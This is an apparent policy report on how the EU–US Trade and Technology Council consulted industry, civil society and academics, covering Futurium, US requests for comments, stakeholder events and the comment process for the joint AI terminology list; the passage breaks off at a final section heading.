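# How the EU–US Trade and Technology Council consulted civil society, industry and academics

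## What the Council was and how to send it a written view

The EU–US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) was a forum in which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and the US government coordinated their policies on trade and technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched it at a summit in Brussels on 15 June 2021, and it was active until 2024. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai chaired it for the United States, and Commission Executive Vice-Presidents Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis chaired it for the EU.

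The chairs held six ministerial meetings, alternating between the US and the EU: Pittsburgh (September 2021), Paris-Saclay (May 2022), College Park in Maryland (December 2022), Luleå in Sweden (May 2023), Washington (January 2024) and Leuven in Belgium (April 2024). Ten working groups of officials did the work between meetings. Working Group 1, on technology standards, handled most of the AI work. The other nine dealt with climate and clean technology, supply chains, the security of communications technology, data governance and online platforms, the misuse of technology against security and human rights, export controls, investment screening, small firms' use of digital tools, and global trade challenges.

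The two sides issued a joint statement after every meeting except the fifth. The statements set out what the governments intended to do but were not binding, so neither the US Congress nor the European Parliament had to vote on them. In *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the Congressional Research Service noted that Congress had had no formal role in approving the results, and suggested that members consider whether results without a basis in US law would last. Each side also kept its freedom to regulate. The European Commission promised respect for the "full regulatory autonomy" of both sides in *Welcome to the Working Group 5*, its description of the working group on data and platforms.

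This legal form made consultation more important for people outside government. A group that fails to persuade a treaty's negotiators can still lobby the legislators who have to approve it. Legislators did not have to approve what the TTC agreed, although groups could still lobby them on domestic laws such as the EU's AI Act. Congress was also short of information about the TTC, and in 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee was still waiting for a report on it from the Commerce Department and the Trade Representative.

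Four questions help to judge how well a forum like the Council consults: whether officials told people in time, whether people could make themselves heard, whether officials used what they received, and whether they gave reasons for what they took up and what they left out. These criteria are this report's own and did not legally bind either government.

### Futurium

The Commission opened its channel for written views on 18 October 2021, nineteen days after the Pittsburgh meeting. The channel was a TTC community on Futurium, the Commission's online platform for discussing EU policies, with a subgroup for each of the ten working groups. In the launch announcement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted in *EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, the Commission invited contributions from businesses, think tanks, trade unions, environmental and other non-profit organisations, and academics. Vestager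 called regular engagement with all interested parties "an absolute must" for the TTC's success. Dombrovskis described the platform as only part of the outreach and pointed to the Commission's regular Civil Society Dialogues on trade. There were also meetings with officials, many of them organised by the Trade and Technology Dialogue, an EU-funded project.

Anyone could browse a public group on Futurium, but under the European Commission's general rules for the platform, only members could comment or create content. Marchal's *Launch of consultation platform for EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, published by the news service Agence Europe, explained that users logged in, supplied some identifying data and then requested access as a "member".

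The European Commission's *How can you engage in this working group Community?* explained to members of Working Group 9, on small firms, how to post a paper. Members opened the "Documents" section, clicked "Add post", and entered a title and a short description. They then uploaded a text, spreadsheet or PDF file of up to 200 MB, or linked to a document elsewhere. Tags were optional. When they clicked "Save", the paper appeared automatically, and every visitor to Futurium could see it.

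Submitting a view was easy. The channel opened within weeks of the first ministerial meeting, and a group did not need to know an official to publish its view there. But the Commission did not promise, in either the launch announcement or the instructions, to acknowledge a paper, answer it or explain what became of it. The instructions also gave members no questions to address and no date by which a view would be most useful, so members had to work out for themselves what the officials were discussing and when.

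That was not always easy. The Commission had promised updates on the working groups' progress, yet one person asked in the Working Group 1 community when the next meeting was and where to find the minutes of the last one. No answer appears under the question. Officials may have published the dates, but someone interested enough to join the community could not find them.

The platform also carried at least one invitation to comment on a set subject. In the summer of 2023, after an event described in the European Commission's *Second Stakeholder Assembly & Debrief*, the Trade and Technology Dialogue opened a comment period on the Transatlantic Initiative on Sustainable Trade, the TTC's programme on trade in green goods. The European Commission later listed the notice, with two comments, among the most popular posts on the community's front page. Those comments probably don't include every reply,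 because people could also respond elsewhere. AmCham EU (2023), which represents American companies in Europe, published its own reply to a survey on the initiative that September.

### Who posted, and what

The European Commission published a list of ten documents from the Working Group 1 community, which gives some idea of who used the channel. Three are reports on the TTC's own events. Of the seven papers from outside, five came from industry: one from IBM, one from DIGITALEUROPE (a Brussels association of technology companies), a joint industry statement on the AI Act, and a position paper on semiconductor standards from the European and US chip associations, listed twice. Of the other two, one came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, and one came jointly from two consumer bodies, the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue and the European Consumer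 Organisation (BEUC). None came from a university. The list may not be complete, since the Commission also showed a post about standards for small firms on another page of the same community.

IBM, for example, used the platform to circulate a general position. In a paper from May 2022, the month of the Paris-Saclay meeting, IBM (2022) recommended a transatlantic research partnership, exchanges of researchers in fields where expertise is rare, and retraining for communities with high unemployment. It introduced its recommendations with the same text in its posts to Working Groups 1, 3 (supply chains) and 7 (export controls). DIGITALEUROPE likewise submitted one paper to Working Groups 1 and 5. A count of posts would therefore overstate the number of separate contributions.

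The Future of Life Institute sent a more specific five-page paper, *Lessons from the NIST AI RMF for the EU AI Act* (2022). It is subtitled "Input for the US-EU TTC", though much of its advice is for the EU institutions that were then negotiating the AI Act. It compares Article 9 of the draft Act, which required developers of high-risk AI systems to manage their risks, with a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting for all AI systems. The institute suggested that the EU encourage all developers and deployers to assess their systems' risks, even when the law didn't class the systems as high-risk, and to involve advocacy groups and the public. It also wanted the EU and US to agree on a common vocabulary. According to the paper, the two drafts already shared five terms (accountability, safety, privacy, transparency and fairness) but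 diverged on others, such as explainability and human oversight.

A shared vocabulary suited the TTC well because officials could write one without changing any law. The EU and US published a list of AI terms in May 2023 and ran a separate call for comments on it. The list came after the institute's paper, but that does not show that the paper influenced it, and Futurium had no procedure that would have let the institute find out.

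Individuals also posted, usually more briefly. Among the posts the European Commission listed for Working Group 5, one proposed a platform for exchanging patients' health data, and another asked for a briefing from the Commission officials in charge of the negotiations. A third, from someone who had followed the stakeholder event in Luleå online, complained that there had been no progress since the previous event in Prague.

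### The US requests for comments

US agencies consulted the public on the TTC at least three times, using their ordinary procedure. An agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, with questions and a deadline, and collects the replies in a numbered public file called a docket.

| Published | Working group | Docket | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2021 | 7, export controls | BIS-2021-0044 | 14 January 2022 |
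| 6 April 2022 | 3, secure supply chains | BIS-2021-0046 | 23 May 2022, later 23 June |
| 5 September 2024 | 10, global trade challenges | USTR-2024-0017 | 21 October 2024 |

The first two came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Its *Request for Public Comments Regarding Areas and Priorities* (2021) asked how the two sides could make their controls on sensitive technologies more transparent, more effective and more alike, and said that concrete examples would be particularly helpful. It also summarised what speakers had told officials at an online event that October, including the complaint that US controls reaching beyond US borders discouraged European organisations from working with American ones. It did not say what officials would do about this complaint.

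For the supply-chain docket, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted information on semiconductors, solar panels, critical minerals and medicines. Its *Request for Public Comments on Supply Chain Issues* (2022) was open to everyone and allowed anonymous comments, but officials were "particularly interested" in hearing from companies active in those supply chains. The original deadline fell a week after the Paris-Saclay meeting, and the bureau extended it by a month so that people could take account of anything announced there. According to Inside U.S. Trade's *Industry groups to BIS*, the docket had drawn over 1,200 replies by the week after the deadline, though that count doesn't show how many contained a worked-out proposal.

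The 2024 request instead followed the joint statement from Leuven, in which the two sides announced that they would consult stakeholders about the TTC's work and its future. Five months later, the Office of the United States Trade Representative published its *Request for Comments on the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024). The request was limited to Working Group 10, which the office led with the Commission's trade department, and gave people 46 days to reply. The office asked how the two sides could expand trade in goods and services, counter unfair practices by third countries such as market-distorting subsidies, and improve their cooperation on labour. Three years after the Council began, it also asked how it could let a wide range of stakeholders comment periodically.

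Submissions had to be in English and no longer than ten pages. The office promised to post them publicly, except for confidential business information, and to review them as it considered future cooperation, but it did not promise to answer them. Contributors received a tracking number to confirm receipt. The Futurium instructions did not mention any such number. The European Commission shared the invitation with Futurium members in *USTR publishes a Request for Comments*, so European groups could learn of it without reading the Federal Register.

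It is unclear how many replied, but at least four business associations did, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). DIGITALEUROPE's *Response to USTR consultation on EU-US TTC Global Trade Challenges Working Group* (2024) credited the TTC with results on AI and other subjects and saw room to expand the work. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) was less satisfied. Its *Request for Comments on the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* said the TTC had fallen short of what many businesses expected, above all on trade.

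The National Foreign Trade Council (2024), an American business group, sent the most detailed of the four replies, which ran to sixteen pages despite the limit of ten. Although the office had not asked about AI, the group objected to parts of the AI Act and warned that detailed disclosure of training data could expose trade secrets. It said bluntly that industry was "often disconnected from the dialogue" and could not see enough of what the two governments were planning. It proposed permanent working groups for individual sectors, which would have given companies ongoing contact with officials. Unless unions and consumer groups had received the same, this would also have widened the advantage industry already had on Futurium.

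None of the three requests concerned Working Group 1, where most of the AI work took place. The one about the TTC's future came too late to shape it, with a deadline after the last ministerial meeting and fifteen days before the US presidential election.

### Closure and present status

After Donald Trump won that election, it was uncertain whether the TTC would continue. Belton and Gruenig (2025), in *The Future of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council*, considered scenarios from closer cooperation to collapse, and noted that the incoming EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had offered to "revamp" the forum. No seventh ministerial meeting followed. In *Welcome to the Trade and Technology Council Community*, the European Commission now dates the TTC to 2021–2024 and describes the format as "no longer active".

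Futurium stayed open for about two years after the forum ended. As late as June 2026, its front page still carried an invitation to create an account and help shape the discussions. The Commission then announced that it would close the community on 30 September 2026 and told members they could browse it until then. The Commission did not mention an archive, and it is unclear whether the papers remain publicly available in one place. Some are still on their authors' websites, including the Future of Life Institute's.

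No EU–US arrangement since 2025 is known to have offered outside groups a similar channel on AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, written amid US tariff threats and pressure on the EU to change its digital laws, judged that the opening for transatlantic cooperation on technology had in some sense "never seemed smaller". The two sides have a newer EU–US Framework Agreement, and a senior EU diplomat discussed its implementation with AmCham EU's board over lunch on 27 November 2026. It is not clear whether the agreement gives anyone a formal way to comment on AI policy.

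## Meetings with officials: who attended and how questions were chosen

Members of Futurium could publish papers there, but they could question officials only at meetings. The Commission officials who chaired Working Group 1 held an online meeting on 3 March 2022. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Event on TTC WG1 on technology standards cooperation* (2022), more than 70 people attended the two-hour session, and thirteen organisations asked questions or gave views. Six of the thirteen were companies or business associations, and two were standards bodies. The others were a consumer organisation, a trade union, a non-governmental organisation, a research organisation and a stakeholder based in the US.

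The consumer organisation asked what the US was doing to reach outside groups, and a business association wanted more direct contact with US partners on AI standards. The Commission published a summary of the questions but not of the answers. At the end of the session, the chairs asked for more suggestions through Futurium, including ideas for involving small firms and civil society in standards work.

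The chairs could let anyone speak on a call with about 70 people. Later meetings drew several hundred, so the organisers had to choose who would speak.

### The Trade and Technology Dialogue

The Trade and Technology Dialogue (TTD) organised many of these later meetings. It was a project run by think tanks and event firms from May 2022 to May 2025. The European Commission paid its whole budget of €1.89 million, although the project served a forum that the EU and the US ran together.

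The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, led the project. Its partners were the European University Institute, which trains doctoral and postdoctoral researchers; the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), an Italian foreign policy think tank; and the event company Forum Europe, also known as Forum Global. The Providence Group, an American consultancy, was the subcontractor responsible for bringing in US stakeholders. IAI's *The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Dialogue (TTD)* lists data and platforms, export controls and small firms' use of digital tools as IAI's own subjects.

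The TTD ran events, from technical meetings for a single working group to sessions with commissioners and cabinet members. It also supplied research when the TTC needed it, including summaries of stakeholders' positions and studies meant to help the two governments reach a common view. By November 2022 its researchers were working on subjects including semiconductors, supply chains and the role of small firms in setting standards.

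According to CEPS's *The Trade and Technology Dialogue* (2022), the TTD took no policy positions, did not act on the EU's behalf and was neither part of the TTC nor its secretariat. But it depended on the Commission for funding, and at its best-documented event it chose which questions two commissioners would hear.

### The question session of November 2022

That event took place on 21 November 2022, two weeks before the ministerial meeting in College Park. Vestager and Dombrovskis spent an hour with stakeholders in a Commission building in Brussels, and other stakeholders joined online. The session began at 9:30 a.m. in Brussels, or 3:30 a.m. in Washington.

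The Trade and Technology Dialogue's *Q&A stakeholder session with European Commission Executive Vice-Presidents* (2022) reports that 373 people registered for the session. Of these, 44% came from business (27% from companies and 17% from trade associations), 17% from European or US government institutions, 14% from non-governmental and non-profit organisations, and 9% from academia. The rest included journalists and think tank staff. The session was attended by 254 people online and 71 in person.

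People could submit a question when they registered, and the TTD received 87. It picked about 30 that it considered a representative cross-section and put them to an online poll, which it advertised on Twitter and by email. It then chose the final eleven, taking into account both the votes and the balance between trade and technology, between working groups, between men and women, and between people online and in the room. It published all 87 questions afterwards but not the votes, so it is unclear how much the votes affected the selection.

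Four of the eleven questions came from business: the employers' federation BusinessEurope, DIGITALEUROPE, the telecoms company Nokia and the aerospace group Safran. Two came from think tanks, E3G, which works on climate policy, and the Center for a New American Security. The other five came from BEUC, the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, the news outlet Politico, an Italian defence college, and a member of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. Business asked 36% of the questions, somewhat less than its share of the registrations, and no trade union asked any.

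The TTD drew up the shortlist before the poll, so voters could not choose any of the 57 or so questions it had left out. Drawing up a shortlist lets an organiser remove duplicates and make room for subjects that few people follow, but also drop questions for being awkward or too technical. A poll takes away some of that power, but it favours subjects with wide appeal and organisations that can ask many members or followers to vote. There is no sign that the TTD used the shortlist to protect its funder, and BEUC's question was openly critical of how the TTC dealt with civil society.

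Few specialised questions were chosen, however. About a dozen of the 87 concerned AI, but the commissioners heard only one, from Eurasia Group, on how the EU could reconcile technological sovereignty with US cooperation on AI standards. They did not hear a question about whether the two sides were agreeing on common risk classes for AI systems, or a request for mutual recognition between the NIST framework and the AI Act. A question about how to follow Working Group 1, and whether it had a meeting schedule, minutes or a work programme, did not reach the final eleven either. Much the same question had received no visible answer on Futurium.

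The TTD also chose none of the six questions filed under human rights, whose topics included spyware and the online safety of disadvantaged people, and none of the nine filed under export controls. People interested in export controls had other opportunities, since the TTD had already held a technical meeting with officials for that working group, and IAI lists another in July 2023.

One of the eleven questions, asked by BusinessEurope's representative, is missing from the published list of 87. She asked what role the TTC could play in dealing with autocratic regimes and how business could be more involved. She may have replaced a question she had sent in earlier, but the TTD did not explain the difference.

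The commissioners had only a few minutes for each answer, since both also gave opening speeches. On AI standards, Dombrovskis said there were many shared concerns with other countries, and Vestager said she preferred to speak of "open strategic autonomy". In the TTD's summary, neither said anything about the standards themselves. Vestager was more specific when the Economic and Social Committee member asked about common legal frameworks. She said the two sides aimed to apply their own rules in similar ways, and mentioned the AI Act and the AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding White House principles.

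The session came too late to change much in College Park, since both commissioners gave speeches listing the results they already expected there. It was more useful for learning what was coming. Written replies to the other 76 questions would have helped further, but the TTD published none.

### Assemblies, workshops and roundtables

Other meetings gave more people a chance to speak, or put them in front of officials from both governments.

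| Date | Meeting | Form | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2022 | Working Group 1 session | Online, 2 hours | Over 70 attended, 13 spoke |
| 21 November 2022 | Question session with commissioners | Brussels and online, 1 hour | 325 attended, 11 asked questions |
| 31 January 2023 | First stakeholder assembly | Online, 2.5 hours | Six discussion groups |
| 31 May 2023 | Panels at the Luleå ministerial meeting | Luleå, with video online | 12 stakeholders and 5 senior officials spoke |
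| 23 and 29 June 2023 | Second stakeholder assembly | Online, 2 hours and 1.5 hours | Separate technology and trade sessions |
| 17 November 2023 | Standards event | Washington and online | About 200 attended, 16 spoke |
| 31 January 2024 | Sustainable trade workshop | Thematic discussions | EU and US stakeholders |

The first stakeholder assembly opened with questions to the Commission, and participants then joined one of six groups. *TTC Stakeholder Assembly*, from the Trade and Technology Dialogue (TTD), set out a task for each group. The group on emerging technologies, for instance, discussed whether officials had chosen the right priorities for standards work and what they could learn from the AI roadmap, a joint EU–US plan on AI risk published in December. Participants could join these discussions without winning a vote, and the TTD collected written views afterwards.

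The assembly was also better timed than the question session. Ministers had agreed in College Park to develop the Transatlantic Initiative on Sustainable Trade but had not settled its content, and one group's task was to recommend what it should include. The next ministerial meeting was four months away. The start time, 3 pm in Brussels and 9 am in Washington, suited Americans too.

The second assembly took place three weeks after the Luleå meeting. According to the Trade and Technology Dialogue's *Second TTC Stakeholder Assembly & Debrief* (2023), its technology session began with a presentation and questions. Participants then chose between a discussion group on emerging technology, including AI, and one on human rights and values online. By contrast, in November the Dialogue had chosen none of the six questions filed under human rights.

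In Luleå, stakeholders sat on panels with the most senior officials from both sides. *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report* (Ford, 2023), a summary written for the TTD, describes two panels of six stakeholders each, one on the green transition and the other on large AI models. The green panel included two environmental organisations, the American union federation AFL-CIO, the US Chamber of Commerce, the battery maker Northvolt and Breakthrough Energy, which promotes clean technology. This was a broad mix for six seats, but Ford does not explain how the organisers chose the speakers, and the summary contains no questions from the audience.

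Some speakers used their few minutes to ask for better access. Breakthrough Energy's Ann Mettler wanted the TTC to open its process to clean technology companies, and Marjorie Chorlins of the US Chamber of Commerce called for sustained and detailed engagement. Blinken seemed to agree with the principle, warning that stakeholders who were not on board at the start of an issue would probably not be there at the end.

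The Commission and the US Commerce Department co-hosted the standards event in Washington, where sixteen stakeholders gave short statements instead of asking questions. About one participant in thirteen spoke, compared with one in thirty at the session with the commissioners. Those who did not speak could respond to a parallel call for comments. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary — Hybrid Stakeholder Event*, the officials wanted a more accurate picture of stakeholders' priorities, which might then inform their work "as appropriate and feasible", wording that did not commit them to using any of the input.

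The work programme for the Transatlantic Initiative on Sustainable Trade (TIST) committed the EU and US to hold a comprehensive stakeholder event, which they did with a workshop in January 2024. The European Commission's *Transatlantic Initiative on Sustainable Trade (TIST) Stakeholder Engagement Event* presents a report with the participants' main suggestions from each discussion. In September 2024, nearly eight months after the workshop, the two trade departments were still working out where to cooperate on the basis of its recommendations, according to the *Readout from U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC) Deputies Meeting* (2024) from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR).

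Each side also met stakeholders separately. The European Commission held at least five meetings on the TTC within its Civil Society Dialogue on trade, which were open to organisations but not individuals. The Commission asks organisations that try to influence EU policy to join its Transparency Register, where they accept a code of conduct and disclose their mission, their funding and whom they represent. Officials and the public can then see which interests are behind a view.

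The US Commerce Department chose a smaller and more balanced group for its own roundtable, which Under Secretary Marisa Lago led. Its *Readout of the U.S. Commerce Department’s U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* lists twelve organisations that spoke in three listening sessions. Four came from industry, including the National Association of Manufacturers, four from civil society, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and four were think tanks or universities. Business had a third of the places, compared with 44% of the registrations for the Brussels session. However, this balance depended on the department deciding who counted as representative. The department called the input "invaluable" but did not publish what any of the twelve had said.

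Stakeholders had less access at the last ministerial meeting, in Leuven. Micol Bertolini, who worked for AmCham EU, wrote for the think tank CEPA that the organisers had invited stakeholders only to watch a public conversation between the leaders. There was no workshop, roundtable or formal consultation.

### The Trade and Labor Dialogue

Unions and employers had their own channel, the Trade and Labor Dialogue, which the EU and US set up at the Paris-Saclay meeting in May 2022. It first met that September, and the European Commission (2022) reported that the agenda included subjects the unions and employers had proposed, such as the effects of digital trade on workers.

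This group also received answers. On 31 May 2023, during the Luleå meeting, union and employer representatives gave Tai and Dombrovskis the European Commission's *EU-US social partners' joint recommendations on combating forced labour*. Tai and Dombrovskis responded at a meeting in April 2024, USTR reported. On 25 September, officials briefed the group on progress, according to USTR (2024). The first reply took almost a year, but the unions and employers could compare their requests with what the governments said they were doing.

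The EU and US published no comparable exchange on AI from the larger meetings. One reason may be that unions and employers had agreed on a single text, which is easier to answer than dozens of separate statements. They also met the same officials repeatedly and could ask what had happened since the last meeting. Consumer groups, digital rights groups and academics had no standing body of this kind in the TTC.

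### The 2024 consultation on the TTC's record

After the Leuven meeting, the Commission ordered a report on what stakeholders thought the TTC had achieved and how the EU and US should cooperate in future. The *EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (TTC) Stakeholder Consultation Summary Report* covers June 2021 to September 2024. It draws on a literature review, on consultations with industry, civil society and trade associations, and on a two-day expert workshop in Brussels in September 2024.

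The literature review could include criticism from people who never attended a TTC event, and experts could test each other's proposals at the workshop. IAI lists the report among the links for its TTD work, which suggests that the project that organised much of the consultation also helped assess it. A reviewer with no part in the events would have been better placed to judge them.

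## How outside comments entered the joint work on AI

Most stakeholder meetings dealt with the TTC's priorities in general. On AI, the EU and US also wrote joint texts. Outside groups had the best chance of changing these texts while officials were still drafting them. EU member states saw at least two of the AI drafts at that stage, but the public did not.

### Drafts for the member states

The first of these was a statement on AI for the Pittsburgh meeting of 29 September 2021. Two weeks earlier, the secretariat of the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet, sent national officials a working draft called *Trade and Technology Council WG1*. The secretariat marked it "LIMITE", which meant officials could not release it to the public.

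The draft committed both sides to a risk-based approach to AI and to principles such as human oversight, transparency and accountability. It also proposed a common toolkit for evaluating biometric identification, including facial recognition, on which digital rights groups probably had views. The text was far from finished, since officials had not yet filled in the passage on US policy, but outside groups could not comment through Futurium because it was not yet open.

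Ministers announced in May 2022 that they would write an AI roadmap. On 18 November, seventeen days before the College Park meeting, the Commission sent the member states a draft and asked them to endorse it. The accompanying note was the Council of the European Union's *Submission of the (draft) EU-US Joint Statement* (2022). A second version followed on 29 November in the Council's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022). Both papers were restricted but later leaked.

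National governments could see where the two sides still disagreed. The revised draft showed, for example, that the EU wanted to say a shared collection of AI metrics would not constrain either side's "regulatory" activities. The word appears in the final text, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). Outside groups knew much less. Before the question session with the commissioners on 21 November, someone asked for details of the roadmap's objectives and expected results. The Trade and Technology Dialogue did not select the question, although the Commission had sent the full draft to governments three days before the session.

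The second version of the roadmap was more open to outside groups than the first, at least on paper. The first already called for consultation plans and expert workshops. In the second, officials added that participation by industry, academia and civil society was "key" to the roadmap's success, and that they intended to consult on all planned activities. They also promised that the collection of metrics would be public. Studies of AI tools would now cover work by academics and civil society as well as by standards bodies, industry and governments.

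The drafts do not give a reason for these changes. National governments may have asked for them, or officials may have been responding to outside criticism. Four days before the date on the revised roadmap, BEUC had complained to the commissioners about the lack of a real exchange, but the timing alone does not show that its complaint had any effect.

When the roadmap came out, the two governments said they had "collected perspectives from relevant stakeholders", according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022). They did not name them, and it is unclear whether any saw a draft. Working Group 1 had met stakeholders in March 2022, and the European Commission had announced a joint EU–US event on technology standards for 6 May. Both dates fell before ministers announced the roadmap, so participants could have offered general advice but not comments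 on its text.

### The consumer groups' objections

The consumer organisation BEUC and the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a network of more than 70 consumer and digital rights groups, responded to the roadmap with a joint paper ten weeks after its release. BEUC published the paper on 13 February 2023 as *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on artificial intelligence*. Both organisations signed the Futurium post, *EU and U.S. consumer and digital groups response to the Joint Roadmap*.

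The paper says that most consumer groups in the EU and US took no part in the consultation while officials were drafting the roadmap. Officials may have consulted other people, so this is consistent with the governments' statement. But the omission of consumer groups was surprising because the plan was partly about protecting people from harmful AI. The two organisations asked officials to consult civil society whenever they drafted an important TTC document.

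The consumer groups also had three main criticisms of the roadmap itself. The first was that it proposed joint work on tests for AI systems but did not say who should carry them out. The groups argued that a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own product, because the company wants to sell that product as soon as possible. At the very least, they wanted independent bodies to assess higher-risk systems.

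Officials had a reason to leave this open. They acknowledged in the roadmap that the EU and US might disagree about who was responsible for assessing risks, and the consumer groups themselves did not want the TTC to interfere with domestic law. Still, the TTC could have prioritized independent evaluators in its own testing work without telling legislators what to require, which is close to the paper's proposal.

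The second criticism was about the roadmap's three expert groups, which covered terminology, standards and tools, and AI risks. The roadmap did not say whether these would include people from outside government. BEUC and TACD wanted officials to publish each group's members and mandate. They also wanted industry, civil society and academia to have equal numbers of places if stakeholders took part. They noted that industry was already over-represented in the bodies that write technical standards, so an expert group with the same imbalance would have reinforced it.

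The most far-reaching criticism concerned the roadmap's call for shared definitions of terms including "risk", "harm", "safety" and "bias". EU product law already used "safety" and "risk" as legal terms, and the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. BEUC and TACD feared that a definition agreed between officials would pre-empt the legislators. A narrow definition of "bias", for example, might not cover every type of discrimination that EU rules addressed.

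TTC definitions could not bind legislators or courts, so they could not pre-empt legislation in a strict sense. They could still have practical influence, because officials intended them for use in developing standards and, according to the paper, standards bodies would settle the meaning of concepts such as bias after the AI Act became law.

The consumer groups welcomed Vestager's promise to hold a workshop on the roadmap. Officials from the Commission and NIST presented the roadmap at a stakeholder event before the Luleå meeting, probably after the paper came out. A one-page summary, the Trade and Technology Dialogue's *TTC Working Group 1*, records that the TTC would not produce standards and that both sides would keep their full autonomy. Participants asked how they could contribute, how officials would involve civil society and human rights experts, and what the roadmap meant for ChatGPT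 and similar systems. The summary does not include the answers. The roadmap had already been published, so participants could influence how officials carried it out but could not change the published text.

### Which terms officials defined

In May 2023, the EU and US published the first edition of the Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. It gives a joint definition for each of 65 terms, usually next to the EU and US definitions that experts had compared.

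The experts left out terms that legislators on either side were still defining, "in order not to interfere" with their work. An annex lists 41 of these "pending" terms, including "risk", "harm", "provider" and "training data". Leaving them out addressed much of the consumer groups' fear. The roadmap had listed risk and harm among the terms to define, but the experts defined neither in the first or second edition. They did not say whether the consumer groups had persuaded them. The Commission also had its own reason for caution, since it was taking part in the AI Act negotiations.

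The experts made at least one exception. Their definition of "input data" draws on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which legislators could still amend at the time.

By the time of the second edition, in April 2024, the EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act. The experts took their definition of "deep fake" from the Act and based their definition of "training data" on it. Both terms had been pending in 2023. On these terms the TTC followed the legislators, as BEUC and TACD had wanted.

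The experts did define "bias" in the first edition, along with "safety" and "discrimination", while the AI Act was still under negotiation. Their rule was to avoid defining terms that legislators were defining, so it did not cover terms that legislators might leave to standards bodies, as the consumer groups expected them to do with "bias". The experts could therefore follow the rule and still agree on a meaning for "bias" before the bodies responsible for it had done so.

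The second edition has a broader definition of bias, which reduces the risk that the consumer groups had described. The first edition defined bias as "systematic and repeatable errors" that create unfair outcomes. The second defines it as an AI system's differential treatment of different groups, whether or not an error caused it, and has a separate entry for "harmful bias".

The new definition of "discrimination" is less reassuring. It refers to differential treatment based on factors "such as" ethnicity, culture or religion, but its examples leave out sex, age and disability, which appear in the first edition's description of EU non-discrimination law.

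### The call for comments on the list

People outside the governments could comment on the list between its two editions, from 27 October to 24 November 2023. The European Commission collected comments through an online form and said it would publish them, while NIST invited comments through its own website. The first edition had encouraged all stakeholders to respond, but they had no way to do so for about five months. The Washington event on standards took place a week before the deadline.

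The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* explains how the experts handled the 34 contributions they received. Most people who posted on Futurium or spoke at a meeting could not expect such an explanation.

The experts first removed comments on pending terms and comments that concerned neither the list nor the TTC's wider cooperation on AI. They considered a submission for inclusion only if it contained a concrete proposal for changing the list. They gave priority to proposals that helped to explain a risk-based approach to AI and advanced EU–US cooperation, and paid special attention to those with authoritative references, such as academic papers or official documents. If a proposal had none, they looked for supporting sources themselves. They then discussed the remaining proposals and agreed on the wording,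 which often differed from what the contributor had suggested.

The 65 original terms fared as follows.

| Result | Number of terms |
|---|---|
| Drew no comments | 24 |
| Drew comments, but the proposals did not meet the criteria | 14 |
| Considered for change but not amended | 3 |
| Amended | 24 |
| Total | 65 |

In all, 41 terms drew comments, and the experts considered changing 27 of them. (These 41 are not the 41 pending terms. The numbers happen to match.)

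The experts also added 13 new terms. They chose nine of these, including "prompt engineering" and "confabulation", based on the comments and their own discussions. The other four, such as "training data", correspond to terms that had been pending in the first edition. The experts had removed comments on pending terms, so the comments could have led to at most nine of the additions.

The experts amended 24 of the 41 terms that drew comments, but some of these changes might have happened without them, because the experts also revised definitions when new sources appeared and new members joined the group. The list of sources cites the call for comments for two definitions, "big data" and "opacity". Opacity originally referred to an AI system whose processes, functions, output or behaviour people could not see or understand. The revised definition also mentions where datasets come from, a small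 but useful change that readers can trace to the consultation.

The rules worked best for people who accepted the list and wanted to improve it. If a consumer group had written that the TTC should not define "bias" at all, as BEUC and TACD had argued in February, the experts could have noted the comment, but their rules would not have let them act on it because it did not propose better wording. They would have removed a comment about the meaning of "risk" at the start. Each rule had good reasons behind it, since the experts needed workable definitions and did not want to interfere with the legislators' work. But the call could not settle whether the TTC was the right place to define these terms.

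The experts said that the proposals on 14 terms had not met their criteria, but did not list those terms or say which criterion each proposal had failed. Contributors therefore could not tell whether a rejected suggestion needed a better source or was outside the scope of the list.

### What silence meant

Nobody had commented on 24 of the terms, and the experts considered this evidence of "an emerging consensus" on them among people working on AI in the EU and US.

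This is possible, as people are more likely to write about a definition they dislike than one they accept. But with only 34 contributions and 65 terms, many terms could have gone without comment by chance. If each contributor had picked two terms at random, about 22 terms would have received no comments. Some contributors probably commented on many more than two, but contributors also tend to concentrate on the same controversial subjects, which leaves more of the other terms without comment. Some may not have had time to read the whole list in four weeks, or may have known little about the more technical terms.

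The experts also set a lower standard for keeping a definition than for changing one. They looked for authoritative sources and a clear case before making a change, but counted the absence of comments as support for the existing definition. They could have tested for consensus directly by asking contributors to mark each term as acceptable, unacceptable or outside their knowledge. Even then, 34 replies would have been little evidence for a claim about the whole field.

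### Who commented and who decided

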